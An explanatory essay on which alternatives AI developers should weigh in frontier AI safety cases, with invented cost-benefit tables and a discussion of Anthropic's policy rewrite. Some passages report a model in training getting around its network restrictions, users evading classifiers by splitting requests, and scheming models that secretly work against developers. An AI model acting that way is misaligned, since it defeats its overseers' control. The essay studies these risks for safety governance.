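# Which alternatives AI developers must consider in a safety case

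## Safety cases and the options a developer can choose between

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites must get a regulator to approve their safety case before they can build or run a facility. Researchers, governments and AI companies have recently begun to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the method to the industrial accidents of the 1960s to 1980s. Until then, companies mostly had to show that their plants followed set design rules, and critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole plant.

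Definitions of a safety case differ in how safe they require the system to be. The British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 requires a convincing argument that the system "is safe" for a particular use in a particular setting. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes this standard as its starting point. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses "acceptably safe", and Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough". These softer terms are more accurate, since no useful system carries zero risk, but they don't specify what the developer has to measure the risk against.

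### What goes into a safety case, and who reads it

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and illustrate these with a hypothetical language model that anyone can use through a free online account. The objective is the claim the developer sets out to prove, which in this example is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer names the relevant dangerous capabilities and argues that the model stays below a red line on each. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside experts who have tried to get the model to behave dangerously, and forecasts of how much it may improve after release.

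The scope specifies which model the safety case covers, with which safeguards, who can use it, and for how long. In the example, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and must write a new case once the model's gains exceed that margin.

The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. AISI adds that failed attempts to break the safeguards can also count as evidence, provided the developer shows that the people who made them were capable and had good reason to try hard.

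The scope of a safety case also tends to obscure the developer's choices. A developer that offers a model to anyone with a free account could have limited the same model to a few hundred vetted laboratories. In the finished case, though, the broader access appears as a background condition rather than a decision that needs an argument.

The developer writes the safety case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it. It then goes to the decision-maker, which may be senior management, the board or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. OpenAI handles this internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may look at the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. The decision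 can also come earlier than release, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would extend safety cases to training runs.

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, although practitioners mostly rate them as effective. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case is less valuable where risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, and they doubt that current methods capture the hazards of frontier AI in enough detail. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

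### The menu of options

Developers have many more than two options when they make a decision informed by a safety case. People in the field usually describe that decision as "go/no-go", meaning that the developer either starts the training run or doesn't, or either releases the model or doesn't.

It can go ahead with mitigations, which lower the risk of a model while work on it continues:

- Data filtering: the developer removes dangerous material, such as detailed weapons research, from the text that the model learns from.
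- Refusal training: the developer uses examples and feedback to teach the model to decline harmful requests.
- Input and output classifiers: separate programs scan users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring: automated systems and staff watch what users and models do, and step in when something looks wrong.
- Security of the weights: the developer guards the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief who had them could run it without most of the other safeguards.

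It can hold back, which goes here by the name of restraint:

- Delay: the developer puts off the start of training or the date of release.
- Smaller run: it trains on a reduced scale first and studies how the result behaves.
- Pause: it stops work in progress and means to resume.
- No training: it never builds the model.
- No release: it builds the model and keeps it from customers.

And it can choose among deployment options, which settle who may use a model, for what and how:

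- Internal use only: the developer's own staff work with the model and nobody else does.
- Vetted users: the developer admits people whose identity and purpose it has checked.
- Staged access: it starts with a small group and widens the circle as evidence comes in.
- Reduced features: it switches off abilities such as browsing the web or running code.
- Open weights: it publishes the model itself, so that anyone can run and alter it and nobody can call it back.

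Every mitigation has weaknesses, and a developer comparing mitigations has to know what they are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of large AI developers, describes them. Filtering everything that might help a weapons maker out of the training data would also remove much of what a vaccine researcher needs, and a model can regain the missing knowledge from a document that a user pastes in. Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo it. Users can get past some classifiers by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public contest that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. They also point out that monitoring mainly detects problems,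 so its usefulness depends on whether somebody acts on the alert in time.

Most forms of restraint have recent examples. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold in August 2026 while it trained on a smaller scale, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Cases where a developer never trained a model are harder to find, since developers don't have to announce projects they didn't start.

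The borders between the groups are a matter of convention, but they can affect what a developer means by "all mitigations". The Frontier Model Forum counts staged access and access limited to vetted users as mitigations. None of its five types of mitigation is restraint; in its account, the developer decides whether to proceed after putting safeguards in place and estimating the remaining risk. A developer that claims to have considered "all mitigations" therefore may or may not have considered a narrower release, and has probably not considered waiting.

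Developers can also combine options. If a developer treats each of the five mitigations as either on or off, and pairs every combination with each of the five deployment options, it has 160 courses of action, even before considering delay. Nobody will write up 160 assessments, so someone has to choose the few that make up the option set, meaning the courses of action that the safety case compares, including the one proposed.

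### Three standards of "safe enough"

Whether a developer needs an option set at all depends on the standard that its case has to meet.

Under an absolute limit, the developer compares one estimate of risk with one fixed threshold. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly lack such numbers, so they use capability thresholds instead, which require certain safeguards for models with certain abilities. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model it classes as High capability. An absolute limit does not require the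 developer to examine any alternative to a proposal that meets it, even if another option would be ten times safer. The developer has to consider alternatives only if the proposal fails. It then adds mitigations and reassesses, and can stop at the first version that meets the limit.

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British rule that a risk must be reduced until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer following this rule has to consider alternatives, because claiming that it could not reasonably have done more is a claim about the measures it left out. The rule's wording does not settle how far the developer must search, including whether postponing a release counts as a further reduction. Buhl and colleagues describe schemes in which the rule applies only to a middle band of risk. Risks above the band are unacceptable whatever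 it would cost to reduce them, and risks below it require no further search.

Under a comparative standard, a developer assesses marginal risk, the risk its system adds to what would exist anyway. Makers of self-driving cars commonly argue that their cars are at least as safe as human drivers. AI developers usually compare their models with what other developers' models already make possible, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies also use several other baselines, including human performance and their own previous models. Under its framework, OpenAI applies a comparative test before any safety case begins, prioritizing a capability only if its risk is "net new" and meets other criteria.

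Assessing marginal risk requires a baseline, but comparing a model with that baseline examines few of the developer's alternatives. When a developer uses its rivals' models as the baseline, it compares releasing its model with not releasing it while everybody else carries on. This does not assess a release to fewer people or with better safeguards. The baseline can also drift. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5 percent over the one before, no single safety case would show an increase of more than 5 percent, but the total risk would have risen by 63 percent. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

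### Feasible and desirable

Someone who objects that a listed alternative is not a real option may mean that it is infeasible or that it is undesirable. Suppose a woman has promised to attend a wedding two hours away, on a night when the roads are icy. If the railway line is shut, taking the train is infeasible. Staying at home is feasible and is the safest option, but she may still have good reason to reject it, because she would miss the wedding. That is a judgement about desirability, which concerns whether an option she can carry out would be better on balance. The answer depends on who is judging, and the bride and the other drivers might well disagree. If she crashes and tells the police that she had no choice but to drive, she is presenting a judgement about desirability as a fact about feasibility.

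Almost any developer can choose not to start a training run, so a developer that calls a pause impossible must be using "impossible" in a narrower sense.

A mitigation may be infeasible because nobody knows how to do it, and this is a fair objection in some cases. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models after training, for example, but a modest amount of further training can often bring it back. A reviewer who requires reliable deletion may therefore be asking for something that does not exist. The objection is much weaker against restraint, which rarely needs new techniques.

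Economic feasibility concerns whether the developer can afford a measure. OpenAI said its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, Help Net Security reported. OpenAI went ahead, so the measure was expensive but feasible for OpenAI. A smaller company might not be able to afford it.

Law can prevent a developer from keeping a model available or from withdrawing it. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on July 1, after the government had lifted the restrictions, as The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. During those weeks, Anthropic could not legally keep the models available, however good the safety case for doing so might have been. A contract with a customer could instead obstruct a withdrawal.

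Competitive feasibility, meaning whether a developer can take an option without losing its place to rivals that do not, is the hardest kind to assess. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions on September 20, 2026. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that stopping hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The complaint is reasonable, but OpenAI did stop, so a pause of that length was feasible, though this is little evidence about whether a year-long pause would be. A developer's claim that it would fall behind is also a prediction about consequences, so it belongs at least partly under desirability, and the company's investors and the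 general public may want different things.

Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice between deployment, delay, restriction and further mitigation as separate from whether a risk is acceptable, with its own criteria. They list several techniques for making this choice, from cost-benefit analysis to methods that test each option against many possible futures, and note that hardly anyone has tried them on frontier AI. A safety case can omit this choice entirely. In the earlier example of the model with free accounts and a limit of one in ten million, suppose that public release carries a yearly risk of eight in a hundred million, while release to vetted users carries one in a hundred million. Both are under the limit. The developer can prove its claim about public release with good evidence and a clearly defined scope, without ever mentioning the safer option. Which other options should a developer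 have to assess before anyone accepts the safety case's conclusion?

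## How the list of options changes a safety case's conclusion

The published methods for AI safety cases are little help with that question, because most of them start after the developer has settled on a proposal and explain how to argue that it is safe enough. Some cover alternatives to the proposal only late, and others don't cover them at all.

### Alternatives in the published methods

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out one of the first methods for making an AI safety case, in six steps. The developer first describes the system, the setting in which it will run, and the decision the developer wants to justify. It then lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the theft of the model's weights, and defends its assumptions about the setting. Next, it divides the system into parts and estimates the risk from each part, then from the parts acting together. The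 case succeeds if the chance of a catastrophe over the planned period of use is below a threshold; the paper's example is 0.1 percent.

The decision stays fixed in all the later steps, and the threshold is an absolute limit, so developers consider alternatives only if the proposal fails.

Clymer and colleagues also want reviewers to read a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. They are responding to an old complaint that the writers of safety cases leave out important dangers and reviewers fail to notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British military Nimrod aircraft, had proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases. Clymer and colleagues would keep both, put the system "on trial", and have regulators pay for enough outside expertise to make the trial fair. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence, among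 others, considered risk cases and rejected them, and that nobody designed them to be used alongside safety cases.

In a risk case, the writers argue against the proposal under review. They win if they show that the model could well cause a catastrophe. If the model's risk is below the threshold, they lose, and they aren't expected to point out that three more months of work would have made the model much safer still.

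Buhl and colleagues allow more consideration of alternatives, because their objectives can include ALARP. But regulators don't always set the objectives. When developers choose their own, they also decide whether the case considers alternatives at all, so Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to examine that choice. A case's scope can also introduce a narrower release as an alternative. If a developer cannot show that a model is safe for everyone, it may have to write a case for a few specific applications instead. The narrower release is then considered only after the case for the wider one has failed. If the wider case succeeds, Buhl and colleagues think both the developer and society benefit, because more people can use the model.

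*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the third of the 2024 texts, shows in detail how a developer could argue that its model can't add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The developer identifies the easiest ways the model could do harm, such as helping someone with technical skills but no security training find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It chooses tasks that stand in for these, such as exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system, and then tests whether the model lifts people to a higher class of attacker. If it doesn't, the developer concludes that the model is safe in this respect even without safeguards.

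If that conclusion is true, the choice between options hardly matters for cyber risk, because a model that can't help attackers is about as harmless when offered through free accounts as when limited to vetted users. Once a model can do real damage, its safety depends on filters, monitoring and access restrictions, all of which the developer could have chosen differently. Buhl and colleagues expect arguments from inability to lose their central place as models improve. If they are right, the case for leaving out alternatives will get weaker with each generation of models.

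Later work has mostly refined the test of a single proposal. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines an AI safety case as a demonstration that the likelihood of catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold for a "given application in a given environment". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, an established method for building safety cases and judging how far to trust them. It addresses the doubts that remain in a finished argument and which to resolve first. This is valuable, but those doubts all concern the argument for a proposal the developer has already made.

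*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the arguments in 112 studies. It counts nine studies that explicitly make comparative arguments and another five that do so in effect. These arguments compare a system with a baseline, as assessments of marginal risk do, and leave out the developer's other options.

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do what safety engineers do, which is to remove a hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In their example, a model has learned dangerous information about weapons from its training data. The developer can't remove all of that information from so much text, so it trains the model on human feedback. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds further safeguards, including training the model to reason about safety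 rules before it answers. Someone responsible for the risk then accepts what remains, and the developer records each step.

They also want this to start early. For example, a developer might change the training data, or consider the dangers of a new model design before building it. A developer that first lists its options when the model is finished has already lost several of them. Filtering the training data is a modest measure before training, but doing it afterwards means training the model again.

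Still, this method adds one measure after another to a system the developer means to deploy. None of these methods has the developer compare a wide release, a narrower release, a delay and no release, and explain its choice.

### A worked example

The following example and its figures are invented. A developer has trained a model that is very useful to biologists and somewhat useful to people who want to make a biological weapon. It has five options, whose harms, benefits and costs are measured in the same unit, such as millions of pounds of expected value. Harm is what remains after mitigation, benefit is everything users and the developer gain, and cost is what the developer spends on safeguards, vetting and waiting. The list leaves out options that need other developers to act too, such as an industry-wide pause.

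| Option | Harm | Benefit | Cost | Loss per unit of harm avoided, moving from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open release, no filter | 10 | 100 | 0 | – |
| B. Release with the current filter | 4 | 95 | 5 | – |
| C. Vetted users only | 1 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| D. Three-month delay and a stronger filter | 1 | 80 | 10 | 6.7 |
| E. No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 |

The developer proposes B. Suppose first that the safety case has to show that harm stays within an absolute limit of 5 units. Open release fails because it would cause 10 units of harm, while B passes with 4. The developer does not have to reduce harm further, although the delay would cut the remaining harm by three quarters.

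Suppose the developer must also satisfy ALARP and counts lost benefit as a cost. Moving from B to the delay loses 15 units of benefit and adds 5 units of spending, for a total cost of 20. It avoids 3 units of harm, at a cost of about 6.7 per unit. Whether the developer must delay depends on the disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than the safety gain the cost must be before the developer may leave a measure out. The developer must delay if the factor is 10, but not if it is 3. Both values are illustrative, and the industries that use ALARP have their own ways of setting the factor. Restricting the model to vetted users costs 15 per unit of harm avoided, and not releasing it costs 22.5, so neither factor requires either measure.

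If the developer leaves the delay off the list but keeps the factor at 10, it compares B with vetted users and with no release, finds both grossly disproportionate, and concludes that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It has considered four options and its arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer could check every figure and find nothing to object to unless they thought of waiting three months.

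A short list can make the outcome needlessly strict as well as too lax. With a factor of 20, if the list omits the delay, the rule requires the developer to restrict the model to vetted users. That produces 45 units of benefit after costs and 1 unit of harm, whereas the delay would have produced 70 units of benefit after costs with the same harm. Developers therefore have their own reasons to want a longer list.

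The example also depends heavily on counting lost benefit. If lost benefit is ignored, moving from B to vetted users costs nothing and avoids 3 units of harm. Not releasing the model is better still, since it avoids all the harm and saves the developer 5. A comparison that counts only harm and spending will therefore always favor not releasing the model, and usually not building it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about artificial general intelligence, noting that never building it would avoid the harms but lose the benefits.

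Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their safety case because they assume that someone else has already weighed them in setting the acceptable level of risk. If the limit of 5 was set this way, a developer that includes lost benefit when it compares B with the delay may be counting the same benefits twice.

The conclusion also depends on whose lost benefits the safety case counts. Suppose that 10 of the 15 units the developer loses by waiting are sales to customers who go to a rival, and that the rival's model serves them equally well and safely. The developer still loses 20 units in total, but society loses only 10, so the loss per unit of harm avoided falls from 6.7 to 3.3. With a disproportion factor of 5, the delay would be grossly disproportionate if the safety case counts the developer's losses, but required if it counts society's. Developers can't determine from this arithmetic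 which losses the safety case should count.

### Where real numbers would come from

Nobody can fill in this table for a real frontier model with any confidence. Goemans and colleagues set their limit in words because nobody can yet reliably measure a frontier model against a numerical one, and they warn that tying test results to a number would suggest more rigour than exists. Ziosi and colleagues similarly object that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and when harms are hard to quantify, both of which are problems for frontier AI.

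Uncertainty in the harm estimates matters more than the choice of factor. If the stronger filter disappointed and left 2.5 units of harm, the delay would cost 13.3 per unit avoided and would no longer be required at a factor of 10. If all the harm estimates were ten times too high, the delay would cost 67 per unit avoided. If they were ten times too low, B would cause 40 units of harm and the delay 10, and the developer could meet the limit only by not releasing the model. An error of that size is quite possible for a risk with almost no track record.

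Very severe harms make this worse. Feakins and colleagues point out that if an existential catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of one is an infinite risk. They propose ALARP as a way around this, since it lets the risk's owner decide that further reductions are out of proportion. But by the arithmetic above, no finite cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm, so ALARP would require the developer to give up the model. Avoiding that result requires putting a finite value on the catastrophe, which ALARP doesn't provide.

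Even without precise estimates, a developer can work out what would have to be true for its choice to be wrong. At a factor of 10, the developer has to accept a delay that costs 20 units if it avoids at least 2 units of harm. Experts who could never agree on an exact figure for the stronger filter might still agree on whether it avoids that much harm. But they can only make this judgement for options on the list.

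### Purpose, baseline and bundling

A developer can list every option in the table and still steer the result by the way it describes them.

The simplest way to narrow the list is to state the project's purpose narrowly. Suppose the developer writes that its aim is to offer the model to the general public this quarter. Releasing it only to vetted users would not reach the general public, a three-month delay would miss the date, and not releasing it would fail too. Open release would serve the purpose but exceed the harm limit. Only B is left, and the developer can truthfully report that no other acceptable option meets its aim. If it had written that its aim was to help biologists find new drugs, the delay and the vetted release would both have qualified, and it would have had to explain why B was better.

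The narrow version writes the date into the purpose, which rules out delay before anyone has estimated what would be lost by waiting. This treats a judgement about desirability as one about feasibility. Speed may be very valuable, for instance if biologists need the model during an epidemic, but the developer should then enter a lower benefit for the delay, where a reviewer can see the figure and dispute it.

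A developer can also define its purpose too broadly. If the purpose is to advance science, buying microscopes for universities is an alternative, and the list never ends. A sensible purpose probably names the benefit and its intended recipients, but leaves the date and the means of access open. A developer that follows Clymer and colleagues can easily define its purpose too narrowly, because in their first step it fixes the deployment setting before it assesses anything.

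A weak baseline has a similar effect. B causes 60 percent less harm than open release but four times as much as the delay. Both comparisons are correct, and a developer that wants approval will prefer the first.

Lee and colleagues found that this part of safety cases is often vague. Many of the studies they reviewed claim that a system is "no worse than" some comparator, without saying whether anyone had established that the comparator was safe or how much worse would be too much. The comparator is often a human or an automated system that nobody formally certified. To illustrate one common line of reasoning, they describe a developer who considers a new language model safe because it does at least as well on safety tests as the popular chatbots. In the invented example, even open release would pass by this reasoning if the popular chatbots each caused 12 units of harm.

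Lee and colleagues would make developers state their comparators and thresholds openly, which would help reviewers spot poor choices. Regulators can also demand better ones. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not bring more risk than the state of the art. This stops a developer from picking the worst system on the market as its comparator. But the state of the art includes only systems that already exist, so a baseline of this kind leaves out the stronger filter that the developer could build in three more months.

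Bundling is harder to spot. The table, for example, combines the three-month delay and the stronger filter into a single option. Suppose the filter would be ready after two weeks, and the developer would spend the rest of the three months on further testing. Releasing after two weeks leaves 2 units of harm, with a benefit of 92 and a cost of 7. Compared with B, the developer loses 5 and avoids 2 units of harm, or 2.5 per unit. The remaining testing loses another 15 to avoid 1 more unit.

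Together, these give the original 20 for 3 units, a ratio of 6.7. At a factor of 3, the developer may reject the whole bundle, even though the rule would have required the filter on its own. At a factor of 10, it must accept the bundle, including two and a half months of testing that the rule would not have required separately. Both a developer that dislikes the filter and a critic who wants a long delay therefore have an incentive to present the two together.

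The starting point of a comparison can bundle measures by accident. Moving from open release to the delay loses 30 and avoids 9 units of harm, or only 3.3 per unit. That ratio is low because the current filter, which loses little, accounts for 6 of the 9 units. With a factor of 5, a reviewer who starts from open release would require the delay, while one who starts from B would not. Starting from B is better because the developer already has the current filter and only has to decide what to add to it.

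When measures do similar work, the developer has to assess each one alone and then the combination, because their effects overlap. Two filters might each stop 2 units of harm on their own and still stop only 2 together, because they catch the same requests. Whichever filter the developer adds to the assessment second will then look worthless. The reviewer therefore has to know which measures do similar work.

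## Should options that a developer cannot adopt alone count?

The developer in the biology example could have adopted any of its five options alone. An industry-wide pause might have prevented more harm, but no single developer can order one. People disagree about whether a safety case should cover such options, and the fullest debate began in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks.

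In its earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy instead lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, the more ambitious measures it thinks the whole industry should take. No leading developer has yet stopped for a year while its rivals carried on, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

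### One developer, one decision

A safety case exists to help someone decide, and a company's board can delay its own model but not a rival's. If the safety case compares a release with a world in which every developer has stopped, the release will usually look worse, but the board still won't know whether to go ahead. The comparison may also lead the board to the wrong decision, because partly carrying out a joint measure can be worse than not carrying it out at all. For example, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, but a driver who had switched alone would have caused a crash.

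In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on several developers. It says that if a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful will determine the pace of development, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

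When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also argued that some safeguards may be impossible for one company to adopt alone, however much it spends. Its example is RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND, a research organisation, calls this standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies.

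Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, defended the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He doubts that a lone pause would persuade anybody. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, so a company that stopped as soon as it lost confidence would have no convincing evidence to show governments. He thinks that the company would look alarmist, that its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money, and that a company leading the race is better placed to propose ending it than one that has dropped out. He doesn't rule out a lone pause, but he doesn't trust himself to specify in advance when it would be right.

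In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached a similar conclusion by asking whether developers could meet a strict standard. He considered a "high-assurance" safety case, which might have to show that the company's contribution to existential risk over its lifetime is below 0.25 percent. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work, he thinks they have a less than 20 percent chance of making such a case.

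One obstacle is security, which would have to reach the RAND standard. Another is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 15 percent chance that the evidence will be favourable enough for him to put the probability of scheming at around 3 percent. Even then, the developer would need to reduce the risk about thirteenfold by other means, such as controls that work even if the model is scheming. He thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a company trying to stay competitive could not achieve even a tenfold reduction with such controls.

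A company that waited until it could make this case might therefore wait many years. Greenblatt would not want a notably more careful company to wait that long, since it could use its powerful models to reduce the danger from other companies' models. His numbers are personal estimates, and the argument only works if the company really is more careful. He expects the heads of less careful companies to reason the same way about themselves. If they do, every company will go ahead because it thinks it is the responsible one, and most of them must be wrong about that.

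Unrealistic options can also do harm if readers mistake them for plans. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is a persistent critic of Anthropic, gives an example in the comments on Karnofsky's post. When he told people that China would steal the weights of any very powerful American model, they often answered that Anthropic had committed to security against state hackers, so such security had to be possible. Habryka thinks some of them would have chosen different strategies if they had known it wasn't.

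Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down if it concluded that a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that its models had not, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund reduce Anthropic's choices to three. It could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause in the old policy, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third option, though their first reaction to the new policy was negative.

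These problems all come from making promises, and a developer can list an option without promising to take it. It misleads nobody by writing that state-proof security would remove most of the risk of theft and that it doesn't know how to achieve that security. So although the history of Anthropic's policy is a good reason not to bind developers to things they can't do, it is a weak reason to leave those things out of a safety case.

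### Where infeasibility comes from

Developers often make options infeasible through their earlier decisions about staff, computing and schedule. If only feasible options count, a developer can therefore shorten the list of options it must consider by planning badly. Suppose a developer signs a contract in January to deliver a model in June, books all its computing power for the next training run, and hires two people to work on security. In May it reports that a delay would break the contract, that it has no computing power for more tests, and that its security team can't take on anything else. These statements are all true, but the developer could have chosen differently in January.

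Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy who reviewed the new policy in the two-part *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), makes a related objection. He says Anthropic has dropped the arrangements that kept it practically able to pause, and he worries that it will therefore not be prepared to. Anthropic now states that it would strongly consider pausing even where its policy doesn't require it, but this doesn't address his worry about readiness. To be able to pause, a company needs contracts that allow late delivery and enough cash to get through the delay.

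The party that judges whether an option is feasible usually also gains from going ahead. Mowshowitz points out that under the new policy, Anthropic decides whether its own argument for safety is strong, and he asks whether readers who are comfortable with that would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. He acknowledges the objection that a government with a veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes. Karnofsky replies that strict promises wouldn't restrain a careless company either, because it would drop them as soon as they became burdensome. He would rather have outsiders compare what companies publish about their risks.

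Mowshowitz also predicts that Anthropic will use its rivals' behaviour as a "basically universal excuse" to go ahead whenever stopping is costly. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company makes a long and costly pause.

Williams and Freund give an example of an option that looks infeasible partly because nobody has asked for it. Anthropic argues that it can't yet commit to broad outside review of its risk reports, since no established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment to work with such organisations would give people a reason to found them. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers are hard to find, because many people in the field know Anthropic's staff socially or might receive donations from them. He adds that the company is already trying out reviews it hasn't committed to. Both points seem fair, and they suggest that outside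 review is difficult today but Anthropic can make it easier.

Governments can make it feasible to adopt options that a developer cannot adopt alone. They can require every developer to wait, help pay for security, or send inspectors. But they need someone to describe each option and estimate what it would achieve, and developers are well placed to do this because they know their own models best. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since it hopes that publishing the gaps between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry will help change policy. Karnofsky is more cautious because, in his experience, officials care a great deal about what is practical and find it much easier to require what developers already do.

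A policy paper rarely estimates how much harm a joint measure would avoid for a particular model nearing release, and the board that approves the release doesn't have to read the paper. These are reasons to include joint measures in the safety case, though a defender of the feasibility limit could say that developers should put them in a policy paper and keep the safety case for decisions they can make.

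Calling an option infeasible can also help make it infeasible. Mowshowitz thinks that when a leading company treats cooperation as impossible, others become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Karnofsky replies that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity whatever Anthropic said. Mowshowitz also quotes the researcher davidad, who thinks voluntary slowdowns could plausibly have led to an international agreement in 2024 but no longer could in 2026. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, endorsed this view. If they are right, the feasibility of this option changed within two years and could change back, so a developer that calls an option infeasible should date the claim and check it again.

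### Two developers

An invented example shows what a safety case can miss if it covers only one developer's options. Developers A and B are each about to train a powerful model. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe for each combination of their choices.

| | B proceeds | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A proceeds** | 10% | 9% |
| **A pauses** | 9% | 2% |

If only one developer pauses, it avoids little risk because the other still builds a dangerous model. Suppose each developer considers what it would lose by pausing as bad as 3 percentage points of risk, so it will pause only if that avoids more than 3 points.

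Developer A writes its safety case on the reasonable assumption that developer B will proceed. Pausing alone would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point but bring a loss equivalent to 3 points, so A proceeds. B reasons the same way, and the resulting risk is 10 percent. A reviewer could check both safety cases and find no mistake in either. A joint pause would reduce the risk by 8 points for a combined loss equivalent to 6, but neither developer has mentioned it.

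Each developer treats the other's decision as fixed, even though both are deciding at the same time and using the same reasoning about each other.

Anthropic worries that a lone pause could hand the lead to a less careful developer. If it did, the two figures of 9 percent might be 11 percent instead, and both safety cases would show that pausing alone makes things worse. The joint pause would still reduce the risk by 8 percentage points, so Anthropic could be completely right about lone pauses without weakening the argument for listing the joint one.

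Even if each company stays within its own fixed limit, their combined risk can be much higher. If ten companies each keep their contribution to existential risk just under 0.25 percent, and the risks are independent, the total is nearly 2.5 percent. Greenblatt recognises this and says he would ideally want a single risk budget for the whole industry, with shares that companies could trade like pollution permits.

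### A promise that one developer can make

Developer A can't order a joint pause with developer B, but it can promise to pause if B verifiably does. A's board could adopt this promise today without anyone else's agreement. As long as B proceeds, A proceeds too and loses nothing.

The promise does change B's safety case. Before, B could avoid 1 point of risk by pausing. Now A will also pause if B does, so B can avoid 8 points while still giving up only 3. A, acting alone, has given B a good reason to pause that it didn't have before.

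This also answers part of Karnofsky's objection that some rivals would see a pause as an opportunity. B can race ahead if A pauses unconditionally, but if A pauses only while B does, B can race ahead only by cheating, and only until A notices. A rival that would lose more than 8 points by pausing, or that doesn't care about the risk, will still refuse. In that case the risk stays at 10 percent, and A is no worse off for having made the offer.

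If developers A and B each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises without either ever pausing. They need to agree on a common start date or have a third party tell them both when to start.

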